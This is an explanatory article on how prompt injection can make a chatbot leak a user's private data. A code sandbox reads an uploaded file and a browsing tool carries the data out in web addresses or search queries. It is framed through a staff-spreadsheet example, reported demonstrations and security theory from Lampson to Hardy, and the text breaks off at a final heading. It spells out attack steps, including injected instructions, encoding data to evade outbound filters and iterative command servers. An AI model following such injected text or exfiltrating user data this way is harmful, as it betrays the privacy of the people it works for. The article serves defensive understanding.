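# Why a code sandbox without internet access can still leak data once a chatbot also has a browsing tool

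## The chatbot, its two tools and the attacker

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can run code on files that a user uploads, and they can fetch pages from the web. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer that products usually call a code interpreter or data analysis. In the standard set-up, the sandbox has no internet connection, but private data can still leave because the block applies only to connections that the sandbox itself tries to open. Whatever the code prints goes back to the language model, which can include it in a request to the browsing tool. That tool runs outside the sandbox and needs internet access to fetch web pages, so its request can carry the data to someone else's server even when the sandbox works as designed.

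For example, a manager might upload a staff spreadsheet in which one column holds each employee's nine-digit identity number. The manager asks for the average length of service in each department, then asks how that compares with published figures for the industry. Neither question requires the identity numbers. But to learn how a file is laid out, a model will often run code that prints the first few rows, and the output it receives will include the identity numbers in those rows.

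### How a tool call works

A language model produces text. To use a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format, and other software carries out the request. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the request consists of the tool's name and arguments, and the model "never runs anything on its own". *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes the same arrangement in OpenAI's system, where the model proposes a call and the platform executes it.

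The application then adds the result to the context, the text given to the model, which consists of the instructions, the conversation and everything the tools have returned. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes this exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs the code, then sends the output to the model in a second request, and the model returns a final answer or another call. The second request also repeats the original prompt and the model's call. The context therefore grows with every turn, and by the fourth tool call it normally contains the results of the first three.

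To read the spreadsheet, the model writes a short program that opens the file, and the sandbox runs it and returns the printed rows. The identity numbers are now text in the context, just like the manager's question. When the model later writes a web request, nothing in the loop itself marks which parts of that text are private and which can be sent.

Providers limit how much output the model gets back, mostly to save space in the context. Xu and colleagues describe a cap for each command, such as 1,000 characters, which keeps the beginning and end of the output and drops the middle. They also advise developers to let the model query the rows it needs instead of putting a whole spreadsheet in the prompt. Both practices reduce the private data that the model receives, but neither is designed to keep data secret, and 1,000 characters can still hold about a hundred nine-digit numbers separated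 by spaces.

It also matters who runs the tools. If they run on the developer's own machines, the developer's program executes each call and can inspect it first. If the provider runs them, a single request can set off several searches and code runs on the provider's servers. Anthropic notes that execution is usually complete by the time the developer sees the calls, so the developer can see which address the model fetched but usually can't block the fetch.

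### What each tool may do

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer code sandboxes that run on their own servers. In Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the model can run shell commands, create and edit files, and process uploaded files. The sandbox has no internet access, so the model cannot install missing software libraries.

ChatGPT's sandbox is similar. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Sean Park found a Linux container with a small web server that receives files and code from OpenAI's systems and returns results. The container has ordinary networking software, but OpenAI blocks its access to the internet. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* also states that the environment cannot make external web requests, and advises users who need outside data to upload it or connect a source. According to OpenAI's *Shell*, the containers that developers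 rent also have no outbound access by default. An administrator must first set up an allowlist (a list of the only addresses to which a tool may connect), and the developer must switch access on in the request.

All of these designs leave one way out of the sandbox, the return path to the provider's own systems. Without it, the sandbox would be useless because it could not send back its results.

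The providers have good reasons for blocking the rest. A sandbox runs code that a model has just written and nobody has reviewed, and Park found that such code could use the full capabilities of the operating system, including programs that keep running in the background. Xu and colleagues warn that a container with unrestricted internet access could expose information to outside websites, touch sensitive internal systems unintentionally, and make it harder to guard against leaked credentials and exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. OpenAI regards even an allowlist as a risk, and tells developers to admit only domains that attackers cannot use to receive data. The block is therefore partly meant to prevent exfiltration, and it does prevent the direct kind, in which a program inside the sandbox sends the spreadsheet to an outside server.

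Unlike the sandbox, the browsing tool can reach the internet. In Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the model supplies an address, Anthropic's servers retrieve the text of the page or PDF, and the text enters the context. The tool needs only an address, not access to the manager's spreadsheet, but the model chooses that address and could put data from the spreadsheet in it. Anthropic warns developers about turning the tool on where Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data. It also restricts which addresses the model may request, but says some risk remains.

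People who use one of these tools will often have the other. Anthropic's current web tools can run code to filter a fetched page before the text reaches the context, and according to Anthropic, code execution is set up automatically. Anthropic also doesn't charge separately for code execution when a request includes those web tools. The software developer Simon Willison reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT could now find a file on the web and download it into the sandbox through a special tool, although the container still could not make outbound requests. Files from strangers can therefore end up in the same folder as the staff spreadsheet.

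### Prompt injection

The manager's questions don't require the chatbot to send an identity number anywhere. An attacker can add that step through prompt injection, which means planting text, often in a web page or file, that the model follows as if it were an instruction.

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. A database, for example, can receive a query and its values separately, so a value that looks like a command never runs as one. A language model receives everything as one sequence of text. Providers mark which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to treat those parts differently. But the marks are part of the same input, and a model may not always behave as trained. OpenAI tells developers that a tool's result should typically be a string of text, which the model will interpret "as needed". If a spreadsheet cell or a line on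 a web page reads like an instruction, the model may act on it.

Training has made crude prompt injection harder. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes early attacks as simple as adding orders for visiting AI agents to a Wikipedia article, which models not trained against such tricks often obeyed. Attackers have since turned to the methods that con artists use on people. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 email, reported to it by outside researchers, that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. The email claimed that the assistant had full authority to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT for deep research on the day's emails about a new employee process.

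That figure comes from one email, paired with one request that suited it, so it doesn't measure how often injections work on chatbots in general. The email does show how ordinary an injection can look. OpenAI argues that detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and that designers should therefore limit the damage when a model is fooled. The company also says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but it doesn't publish a rate.

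OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data, is based on the same idea. It limits outbound requests, the last stage of a theft, but does not keep injections out. OpenAI says they can still appear in a cached web page or an uploaded file.

### The threat model

A threat model sets out what a defender wants to protect and what the attacker can do and see. Here the defender wants to protect the spreadsheet and everything else the model can read. Park counts conversations, uploaded documents and memory (the details that a chatbot keeps about a user between conversations) among the main targets. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* adds connected apps, which for many offices means a shared drive with more spreadsheets. The concern throughout is secrecy rather than tampering. Park also demonstrated tampering, using an injection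 that planted a background program in the sandbox and rewrote the links in a user's Word and Excel files. That can do real harm, but it needs no outbound connection from the sandbox.

A chatbot can leak a user's private data even if the user has uploaded nothing. *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running collection on Willison's weblog, describes a July 2026 demonstration in which Ayush Paul used a website to extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude through its browsing tool. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability. Willison attributes such leaks in general to the "lethal trifecta", his name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication in one system.

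The attacker controls some of the text that the model reads. This text may be a web page the model visits, a file that a colleague forwarded and the user uploaded, or a prompt that the user found online and pasted in. The attacker has no access to the user's account. Park treats stolen accounts as a separate case, since a thief who can log in can read the conversations directly. The attacker may also run a web server and choose what each visitor sees. Paul's site showed its hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the page in an ordinary browser would not have seen it.

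The attacker can see only the log of their own server, not the chat, the context or the inside of the sandbox. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly record the addresses that visitors request, so a private value inside an address ends up in that log. The user may notice nothing, because the chatbot can make such a request in the background while it loads an image or previews a link. Security researchers have known about this for years. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the blog's author told OpenAI in early 2023 about an exfiltration method that required no click from the user. He found that OpenAI had little interest in fixing it, while Microsoft changed Bing Chat that May.

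Another assumption of the model is that code inside the sandbox cannot connect to the internet or break out into the provider's other systems. Real sandboxes sometimes fail to prevent this, and Park concludes that isolation alone does not guarantee secure execution. The assumption is still useful at the start because it rules out every explanation that depends on a faulty sandbox. Any remaining leak of the spreadsheet has to pass through the return path, and so through something outside the sandbox that handles its output.

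### Leaks without an attacker

Private data can take the same route even when nobody is trying to steal them and there is no hostile page or injection. Suppose the manager asks whether an employee's professional licence is still valid. The model might put the employee's name and identity number into a search query because both look relevant. That would send the number to a search company or the operator of a website.

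Such a recipient probably isn't interested in the number but may well keep it. Anthropic warns that website publishers may retain any parameters in a URL that Claude fetches. This applies even to customers with a zero data retention arrangement, because that arrangement covers storage by Anthropic and cannot bind the website's owner.

The two kinds of leak call for different defences. An attacker chooses what to take and can have the model disguise it or send it in pieces to get past a filter. An accidental leak tends to be in plain form and limited to what the task seemed to require, so a check for nine-digit numbers in outgoing requests has a fair chance of catching it. A filter that searches incoming pages for hostile instructions would miss an accidental leak, because the pages contain no such instructions. A check on outgoing data can work in both cases, and OpenAI applies one to the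 searches that ChatGPT makes during deep research and to the pages it opens.

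## How a file in the sandbox reaches an outside server

The chatbot needs both tools to compare staff service with industry figures for the manager. It uses the sandbox to calculate the department averages and the browsing tool to find the published figures. Suppose one of the pages it finds contains an instruction injected by an attacker who wants the finance director's identity number.

### From the web page to the server log

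The manager is entitled to use the file and the chatbot accepts its format, so the upload passes every check and the provider's systems place the file in the sandbox.

The model then searches the web and asks the browsing tool for a page of industry figures. The tool checks the address and allows it because it came from the search results and contains nothing private. An attacker can prepare for this search. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, describes a hostile site that ranks high for a relevant query and hides its instruction in text that a human visitor would not see.

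The application adds the text of the page to the context. The provider may then run a filter for injections, but OpenAI warns in the same guide that no automated filter can catch every case. The instruction might look like a note from the publisher offering detailed figures to employers who supply a staff reference. A filter that looks for crude commands would probably miss it.

What happens next depends on the model's training. If the training fails, the model writes a short program that finds the finance director's row and prints the identity number. The sandbox limits running time, storage and network connections, but the program stays within these limits because it only reads a file that the manager uploaded for analysis. *Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter* describes how one user got round the sandbox's apparent rules in 2023. In the comments, someone who claimed to have worked on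 the feature said that OpenAI did not intend the Python interpreter or the model to be a security boundary. The commenter described the lack of internet access as a protection for other people.

That protection would stop a program from sending the number out directly. *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, a 2026 user post on OpenAI's forum, reports that ChatGPT tried to fetch Apple's documentation with code in the sandbox but failed because the sandbox could not look up outside addresses.

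The program in this example only prints the number, which is short enough to pass any cap on output, and the application returns it to the model. The attacker may not need the program if the model already printed the finance director's row when it first opened the file.

The model then requests a second web page, this one on the attacker's site, with the nine digits at the end of the address. A simple browsing tool checks that the address is properly formed and that the site is not on a blocklist. The address passes both checks because the attacker runs an ordinary public site and long numbers are common in the addresses of articles and products. The tool cannot compare the digits with the identity column because it has no access to the spreadsheet. Current products also limit which addresses a model may request, which stops the simplest version of this step. However, *An Empirical Study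 of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) reports a February 2026 test in which a fictitious birthday reached the researchers' server log through ChatGPT's web tool.

A search query can carry data out of the sandbox, just as a web address can. In an invented example from OpenAI's guide, a model looks up a sales contact in a company database, reads a hostile web page, and then copies the contact's whole record into its next web search.

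Finally, the attacker's server logs the requested address and returns a page, and the attacker reads the number in the log. The chatbot finishes the comparison, so the manager gets a useful answer and has little reason to check which pages the chatbot fetched. People are even less likely to watch longer tasks. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* warns that a research run often takes more than ten minutes, during which data from the user's email can end up in queries to another connected tool.

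The sandbox restricted only the program's own connections, and the browsing tool restricted only the form and destination of the address. Nothing recorded that the nine digits in that address had come from the spreadsheet.

### Two early demonstrations

Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this kind of theft in May 2023, when ChatGPT supported plugins, add-ons from other companies that the model could call as tools. According to *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he first noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT start a flight search through the Expedia plugin. A reporter repeated the trick for the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*. He added an instruction to a copy of one of the site's articles and asked ChatGPT to summarize it. ChatGPT then looked up flights from Seattle to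 Hawaii without asking him.

An unwanted flight search does little harm, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with access to private data. He chose a Zapier plugin that could read a user's email once given permission, and combined it with WebPilot, which fetched web pages. When the user sent ChatGPT to Rehberger's page, the injected text made it fetch the latest email through Zapier and summarise it in 20 words. ChatGPT then encoded the summary, added it to an address on a server Rehberger controlled, and requested that address through WebPilot.

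This attack involved no code sandbox. The data came from an email account instead of a spreadsheet, and the model summarised and encoded it itself. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* quotes ChatGPT's reply, which stated that it would find the email, encode a summary and load the resulting address. An attentive user could have seen the theft under way, but the injected text included an instruction not to ask for permission.

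Willison raised a similar worry about a database plugin he had written. According to The Decoder, he pointed out that if a user also added an email plugin, a hostile email could make ChatGPT look up the most valuable customers and hide their details in a link.

Zapier responded to Rehberger's demonstration by requiring an authenticated confirmation. Rehberger considered the authentication essential because an attacker could otherwise tell ChatGPT to click a confirmation link in the chat. His later review, *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), is less clear about what the confirmation covered. It describes a request for approval before the plugin sent an email, but his attack had only read one, so a confirmation limited to sending would not have stopped it. Zapier could also protect only its own plugin, and the same attack could work with any other plugin that had access to private data.

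OpenAI eventually removed plugins. Their replacement, Actions, lets a developer require the user's confirmation for an operation, but Rehberger says Actions have the same problem.

The second demonstration is closer to the staff spreadsheet example. By November 2023, paying ChatGPT users could upload files, analyse them with Code Interpreter and give the chatbot web addresses to read, all in one conversation. Rehberger pointed out the danger in a post on 10 November, which is reproduced in Windows Central's *ChatGPT's new code interpreting tool could become a hacker's paradise*. Avram Piltch then tried the attack for Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole*.

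Piltch uploaded a text file that contained an invented password and API key (a code that gives a program access to an online service). He also set up a web page with a weather forecast and an injected instruction, and pasted its address into the chat. ChatGPT summarised the forecast. It also encoded the contents of the uploaded file, put the encoded text in a web address on Piltch's server and requested that address. The server saved the credentials. The attack also worked when Piltch used a CSV file, a common format for spreadsheet data.

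The attack worked often but not always. In some sessions ChatGPT refused to load outside pages, and in others it replied that it was not allowed to send file data this way. Sometimes it produced a link that Piltch had to click before any data left. He gave no count of successes and failures, so the success rate is unknown. He also had to paste the malicious address himself, and he acknowledged that this made the attack less likely in practice. But he pointed out that a reader's comment or a compromised website add-on could put an injection on a page the user had good reason to trust.

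Piltch reported no fix. In December 2023 OpenAI addressed a related leak, in which the chat window loads an image from an outside server and the image's address carries the data. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, explains that the chat page began to check whether an image was safe before displaying it. The change did not cover pages that the browsing tool fetched.

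OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025), a safety document for its research agent, treats the two tools as separate risks. It lists the sandbox's lack of internet access as a precaution against the dangers of running code. Under prompt injection, it lists a different safeguard, which prevents the agent from constructing arbitrary web addresses and visiting them. Only this second safeguard addresses the route Piltch used. The card's example of a secret that prompt injection could expose is an API key that a user has included in a question about code.

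Attackers could still extract data. Later in 2025, the security company Radware described *ShadowLeak*, an attack on ChatGPT's deep research agent when the user had connected it to Gmail. A single crafted email made the agent leak data from the inbox without a click from the user. The data left from OpenAI's own servers, so an employer that monitored only its own network would not have seen the transfer.

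### The lethal trifecta

Both 2023 attacks depended on the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and external communication, and no single tool supplied all three. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) defines untrusted content as any text or images that an attacker can influence, and external communication as any channel that could carry stolen data. He argues that an attacker can easily trick a system with all three into fetching the private data and sending it out.

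The table applies his test to the manager's chatbot.

| | Private data | Untrusted content | External communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sandbox | Yes: it opens the staff spreadsheet | Only if a hostile file gets in | No: it cannot open a connection |
| Browsing tool | No: it cannot open the spreadsheet | Yes: it returns text from strangers' pages | Yes: each request reaches an outside server |
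| Both in one conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither tool has all three capabilities, but the pair does, because the model passes text between them.

Two entries depend on how the manager uses the chatbot. If a colleague forwards a spreadsheet with an instruction hidden in a cell, the sandbox supplies both private data and untrusted content, though it has no way to send anything out. The browsing tool's "No" refers only to the spreadsheet. The model may already have access to other private data, as in Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, which needed no uploaded file.

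A single tool can also have all three. Many such tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside services to a model. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes the example of an MCP tool for the database service Supabase. The security firm General Analysis described how a customer could plant an instruction in a support ticket. A developer's assistant would read the ticket, copy credentials from a private table and post them back into the ticket. No web request was necessary because the customer could read that part of the database.

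The trifecta shows whether a theft is possible but not how often one would succeed. Piltch's attempts met all three conditions, but some still failed because the model refused. The trifecta also doesn't cover accidental leaks, which need only private data and external communication.

Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the cases he had collected, usually by closing the outbound route, but that they cannot do this for people who assemble their own sets of tools. The manager's chatbot is easier to protect because one company supplies both the sandbox and the browsing tool and can restrict how they work together.

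A graph shows the same thing about the pair. An arrow means information can pass from one node to the next, and a double arrow means it can pass both ways.

```
file → sandbox ⇄ context ⇄ browser ⇄ outside server
```

The network block prevents the sandbox from connecting directly to the outside server, but a file's contents can still reach the server through the chatbot's context and the browser. Without the browser, anything the sandbox printed into the context would stay within the provider's systems and the user's own chat. The browser could still send out what was in the context if there were no sandbox, but the file's contents would have no way into the context. A security review of either tool alone would therefore miss the leak, because the sandbox can't reach the server and the browser has no direct access to the file.

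### What the sandbox adds for an attacker

The sandbox holds the file and also gives the attacker a way to process it. Suppose the staff spreadsheet has 2,000 rows and the attacker wants the identity numbers of the three directors. The model can run code that searches every row and prints those three numbers. Without code, the application would have to put the relevant part of the file into the context, and the model would have to find the right rows by reading.

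The attacker doesn't need to know much about the file beforehand. Piltch's injection contained instructions for ChatGPT to take all the files in the upload folder, whatever their names. Code can also list the columns of an unfamiliar spreadsheet or search several files for values that look like passwords.

Code can sometimes read a file that another tool will not open. Willison's collection includes an attack by the security firm PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, in which a web page disguised as a technical guide contained a request for the user's cloud credentials. Antigravity's file-reading tools would not open the file containing them, so the model, Gemini, read it with a shell command. A separate browsing agent was then meant to send the credentials to an outside site. Antigravity ran its commands in the user's own workspace rather than an isolated sandbox, but a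 chatbot with a sandbox and a browsing tool can leak data in the same way, with one tool reading the secret and the other sending it.

Code also makes the data smaller and harder to recognise. A program can rewrite any nine-digit identity number as five characters drawn from a set of 64 letters, digits and symbols, because five such characters have slightly more than a billion combinations, enough to cover every nine-digit number. A filter that searches outgoing requests for nine-digit numbers would find nothing, and the three directors' numbers would take up 15 characters instead of 27. A program can also convert spaces and line breaks, which an address cannot contain, into characters that it can. In the May 2023 attack, the model had to encode a 20-word summary by itself, whereas code can encode a whole file without errors.

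*Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) tested attempts to extract hidden instructions and files from customised versions of ChatGPT. In the main test, the attempts succeeded against all 120 with a code interpreter and 90 of the 96 without one. This suggests that the code interpreter helped with extraction but was not necessary. The results do not show whether files can leak through web requests, because the attacker was the person typing in the chat and could read the output on screen.

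A program can compress a large spreadsheet, but the length of an address still limits how much of it can leave in one go.

### From the web into the sandbox

Information also moves along the graph from the outside server to the sandbox, and ordinary work depends on this. Unique's *Code Execution*, the manual for a commercial AI product, explains that the product's sandbox has no outbound internet access, so anyone who needs live market prices or news must get them through web search and pass them into the code interpreter. The manager's comparison also uses industry figures from the web in a calculation on the staff data.

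Once the model has read the attacker's page, instructions injected there can influence the programs it writes for the sandbox, including which rows they select and how they encode them. Rehberger's late 2023 talk *New Important Instructions* lists code execution and data exfiltration among the dangers of blindly trusting a model's output.

Some products can also bring whole files in from the web. *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026) describes a test of the tool that saves web files in ChatGPT's sandbox. The tool refused an address that the model had put together itself, because it had not already appeared in the conversation. This rule makes it harder to send data out in the request for a file, but it does not restrict what the file contains. If the model downloads a spreadsheet of industry figures and prints its first rows,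 any instruction in those rows enters the context as sandbox output, even though a stranger wrote it.

The consequences can be worse on a machine with a network connection. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger describes a web page that got Claude, while it was operating a computer, to download and run a hostile program that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. In an isolated sandbox, the same program could not contact the attacker directly and would need the model to send its messages through the browsing tool.

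Because the model can carry messages both ways, the attacker can steal data more than once. The attacker could use the first injection to get only the names of the spreadsheet's columns. The model would send them out in a web request, and the attacker's server would reply with a page containing the next instruction, tailored to the file's layout. Rehberger reports that he built a working system of this kind by planting instructions in ChatGPT's memory, so that it kept returning to a central server for new instructions. With a sandbox in the conversation, each new instruction could be to search the manager's files.

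## Why two tools that are each contained can leak together

The sandbox's network block controls which connections a program can open, but the manager cares about where the contents of the spreadsheet end up. Computer scientists worked out this difference in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for shared computers and military systems. Their definitions let us say exactly what the block guarantees and what it doesn't.

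### Confinement

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The computer can stop the program from opening files without permission. But the program must read the customer's data to do its job, and it may then pass that data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that the customer will generally not notice such a leak, whereas wrong answers would at least be evidence of a fault.

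Lampson called a program confined if it cannot transmit information to any other program "except its caller". The exception was harmless in his setting because the caller was the customer, who already had the data.

In a chatbot, the caller is the application that runs the language model, so a sandbox can fully meet Lampson's definition and still return the identity numbers to the model. The application acts on the manager's behalf, but it also reads web pages written by strangers and can call other tools.

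Lampson's simplest rule was that a confined program should not call any other program, but he considered this impractical because ordinary requests to the operating system would break it. His second rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call another program if the other program is trusted or also confined. Code in the sandbox obeys this rule because it never calls the browsing tool. But the provider has not confined the model, which receives the contents of the file the code opens and then calls the browsing tool. That tool contacts an outside server that nobody can trust or confine.

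In one of Lampson's examples, a program's owner must receive a copy of the customer's bill, so the program can encode the customer's data in the amount. Lampson estimated that a strict format could cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but would not eliminate it. A web request can leak data in a similar way, because an outside server must receive an address before it can return a page, and the address can vary with the data. Lampson's full remedy, which he called masking, was to let the caller determine everything that goes into such a channel. In the spreadsheet example, the manager, rather than the model, would choose the address.

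### Access control and information flow

Access control determines who may open a file or a connection, while information flow concerns where the content goes afterwards. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) observed that most access controls covered only immediate access, not the paths that permissions create in combination.

Each of the chatbot's permissions is reasonable by itself, but together they let the contents of a file in the sandbox pass through the chatbot's context to any public site.

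Denning's model exposes the problem. It gives every piece of information a security class, such as public or private, and states which classes may flow into which. If information may flow from class A to class B, and from B to C, then the policy must also let it flow from A to C. Denning justified this with a program that copies a value from one variable to a second, then from the second to a third. If both steps are allowed, a ban on copying directly from the first to the third achieves nothing. The chatbot's rules have this inconsistency:

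```
file → context           allowed
context → outside site   allowed
file → outside site      forbidden
```

The network block enforces the last line only against direct connections, and the first two lines allow a way around it. Making the policy consistent would require changing at least one of the three lines.

Denning also set a rule for combining information. A result computed from several inputs must be at least as restricted as each of them, so a figure calculated from public industry data and private staff data is private. Applied strictly to a language model, the rule makes everything the model writes after reading the spreadsheet private, because any part of the context may have influenced it. Even a harmless search for industry figures would then be forbidden. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* used the same model to check conventional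 programs more finely, proving that nonconfidential results could not depend on confidential inputs. That method relies on reading the program's individual statements, and a language model has no comparable statements that show how it chooses its words.

Information can also flow without anyone copying it. In Denning's example, b starts with a nonzero value, and a program sets it to zero if a is zero. Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the program never changed b. She called this an implicit flow. A model could produce one by fetching one page if the finance director earns more than a certain amount and a different page otherwise. Neither address would contain anything from the spreadsheet, but someone reading the server's log could tell from the page requested whether the director earns more than that amount.

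Access control is still necessary, and Denning concluded that a practical system needs both.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a test that does not require tracing every path. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This means that for every possible sequence of commands, the second group's output must stay the same when the first group's commands are removed. If the first group creates a secret file, for example, someone in the second group who asks for it must still get the reply that no such file exists.

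For the chatbot, let *a* stand for everything the attacker supplies, *x* for the private data, and view(*a*, *x*) for everything the attacker can observe. Noninterference then requires that, for every *a* and any two secrets *x* and *x'*:

```
view(a, x) = view(a, x')
```

This version compares runs with two different secrets, whereas Goguen and Meseguer compared runs with and without the secret commands. The two-secret version follows from theirs. If deleting either *x* or *x'* leaves the view unchanged, then the views with *x* and with *x'* both match the view with no secret, and so match each other.

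The words "for every *a*" make the requirement demanding. A chatbot that resists 99 injections and obeys the hundredth does not meet it.

Code in the sandbox has two outputs, its network traffic and the text it prints. The printed text, S(*a*, *x*), depends on *a* because an injection can influence what code the model writes. If the model passes this text to the browsing tool, B, which turns it into a web request, the attacker's server records B(S(*a*, *x*)). Suppose two spreadsheets are identical except for the finance director's identity number, and the attacker uses the same injection on both.

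| Output | Number is 111111111 | Number is 222222222 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox's network traffic | None | None |
| Attacker's server log | Address ending in 111111111 | Address ending in 222222222 |

An attacker who could watch only the sandbox's network traffic would learn nothing, because that traffic is the same in both cases. But the server log differs, and one pair of cases with different logs is enough to show that the whole system lacks noninterference.

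The network block guarantees noninterference only for the sandbox's network output. It doesn't cover the result returned to the chatbot, which has to depend on the spreadsheet to be useful, as a department average does. Adding the browsing tool leaves the sandbox's guarantee intact but connects the unprotected result to the attacker. If that result, S(*a*, *x*), were the same for every *x*, then B(S(*a*, *x*)) would be the same too, whatever the browsing tool did with it.

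Goguen and Meseguer's definition assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, but language models usually generate text partly at random. For a chatbot, the probability of each possible server log therefore has to be the same for *x* and *x'*. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) discusses a simpler family of "possibilistic" definitions, which consider only which observations are possible. These are too lenient here because a model might write any nine digits by chance, so every log would be possible with every spreadsheet, even if the model sent the real number 99 times out of 100.

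### Secure parts that leak when joined

A system can also leak even when every component meets a security property at all of its outputs. Daryl McCullough worked on this problem in the late 1980s, in papers including *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). A later report he co-wrote, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), gives an example with two small machines.

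The property in the example is possibilistic, meaning that whatever an ordinary user observes must be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs. Each machine can send secret messages at any time, and it counts these together with the secret messages it receives. After a stop signal, it publishes whether the total is odd or even. A user who reads "odd" cannot tell how many messages came in, because the machine may have added one itself. Each machine therefore has the property when it runs alone.

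If the machines send their own messages to each other, and the first machine's stop signal ends both counts at the same moment, then every message between them adds one to both totals, while a message from outside adds one to only one of them.

| Messages between the machines | Outside messages to the first machine | First machine publishes | Second machine publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Odd | Odd |
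| 4 | 0 | Even | Even |
| 3 | 1 | Even | Odd |
| 4 | 1 | Odd | Even |

If the two results differ, the user knows that at least one secret message came from outside. Each machine's extra messages disguised its count when it ran alone. Once the machines are connected, both counts include those messages, so they no longer hide anything.

Brackin and colleagues attribute the weakness to timing. If a secret message reaches the second machine just before the stop signal, the published result changes, because the machine has no chance to send another message in between. McCullough's stronger property, restrictiveness, forbids this by requiring that secret inputs change nothing that affects later public behaviour. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents restrictiveness as a property that survives when systems are joined. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and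 Meseguer studied, restrictiveness is the same as noninterference.

McCullough's result matters more for repairs than for explaining the spreadsheet leak, because a provider could certify each tool separately and still have a chatbot that leaks. It does not explain the spreadsheet leak because his machines were secure at every output, and the sandbox's printed text was never secure in this sense.

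That risk depends on how the tools are connected. In a cascade, one system's output feeds the next, and nothing returns to the first. McLean showed that several possibilistic properties, including a generalised form of noninterference, still hold in a cascade. Fewer are guaranteed to hold with feedback, where output also returns to the earlier system. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when there is no feedback.

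In a working chatbot, the path from file to sandbox to browsing tool is part of a feedback loop rather than a simple cascade, because a fetched page can shape the next program the model writes.

McLean found that both arrangements preserve one strict property, separability, which requires the secret and public sides of a system to behave as if they were independent. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* describes this requirement as unrealistic in practice. The manager's request, for example, would violate it because the public industry figures have to reach the calculation on private staff data.

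### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also let the compiler write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there, but the same folder held the company's billing records. When a customer who had no permission to change the billing file named it as the place for debugging output, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

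Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using. He also pointed out that its code was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare added the permission. A browsing tool can likewise become dangerous, without any change to its own code, when a provider gives the model access to private files.

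In the spreadsheet theft, the language model is the deputy. It can read the file and fetch pages because it is working for the manager. The attacker cannot open the file and supplies only text, but the model follows the instructions in that text using the manager's authority. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends viewing prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy", since the technology does not distinguish instructions from data. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC author's advice that a system may be a poor use for a language model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

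Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and Tymshare would give it a separate one for the statistics. A customer with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

The Record reports that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. A model cannot reliably keep track of whose request it is carrying out. Software around the model could still require a capability for each tool call, but that might not stop this theft. The manager is entitled to read the spreadsheet and to visit public websites, so each action would pass its own check. Tymshare's customer had no right to the file that the compiler damaged, whereas the manager has the rights needed for both actions but never authorised the transfer of data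 from one to the other.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, formally define freedom from such attacks and relate it to information-flow integrity. Integrity concerns whether untrusted input can influence what a system does, while secrecy concerns whether private data can reach outsiders. The theft violates both, because the attacker's text influences the request and the request contains the identity number. If the model puts an employee's number in a search query by mistake, only secrecy fails, so preventing confused deputy attacks would not prevent every leak.

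### Is the browsing tool alone at fault?

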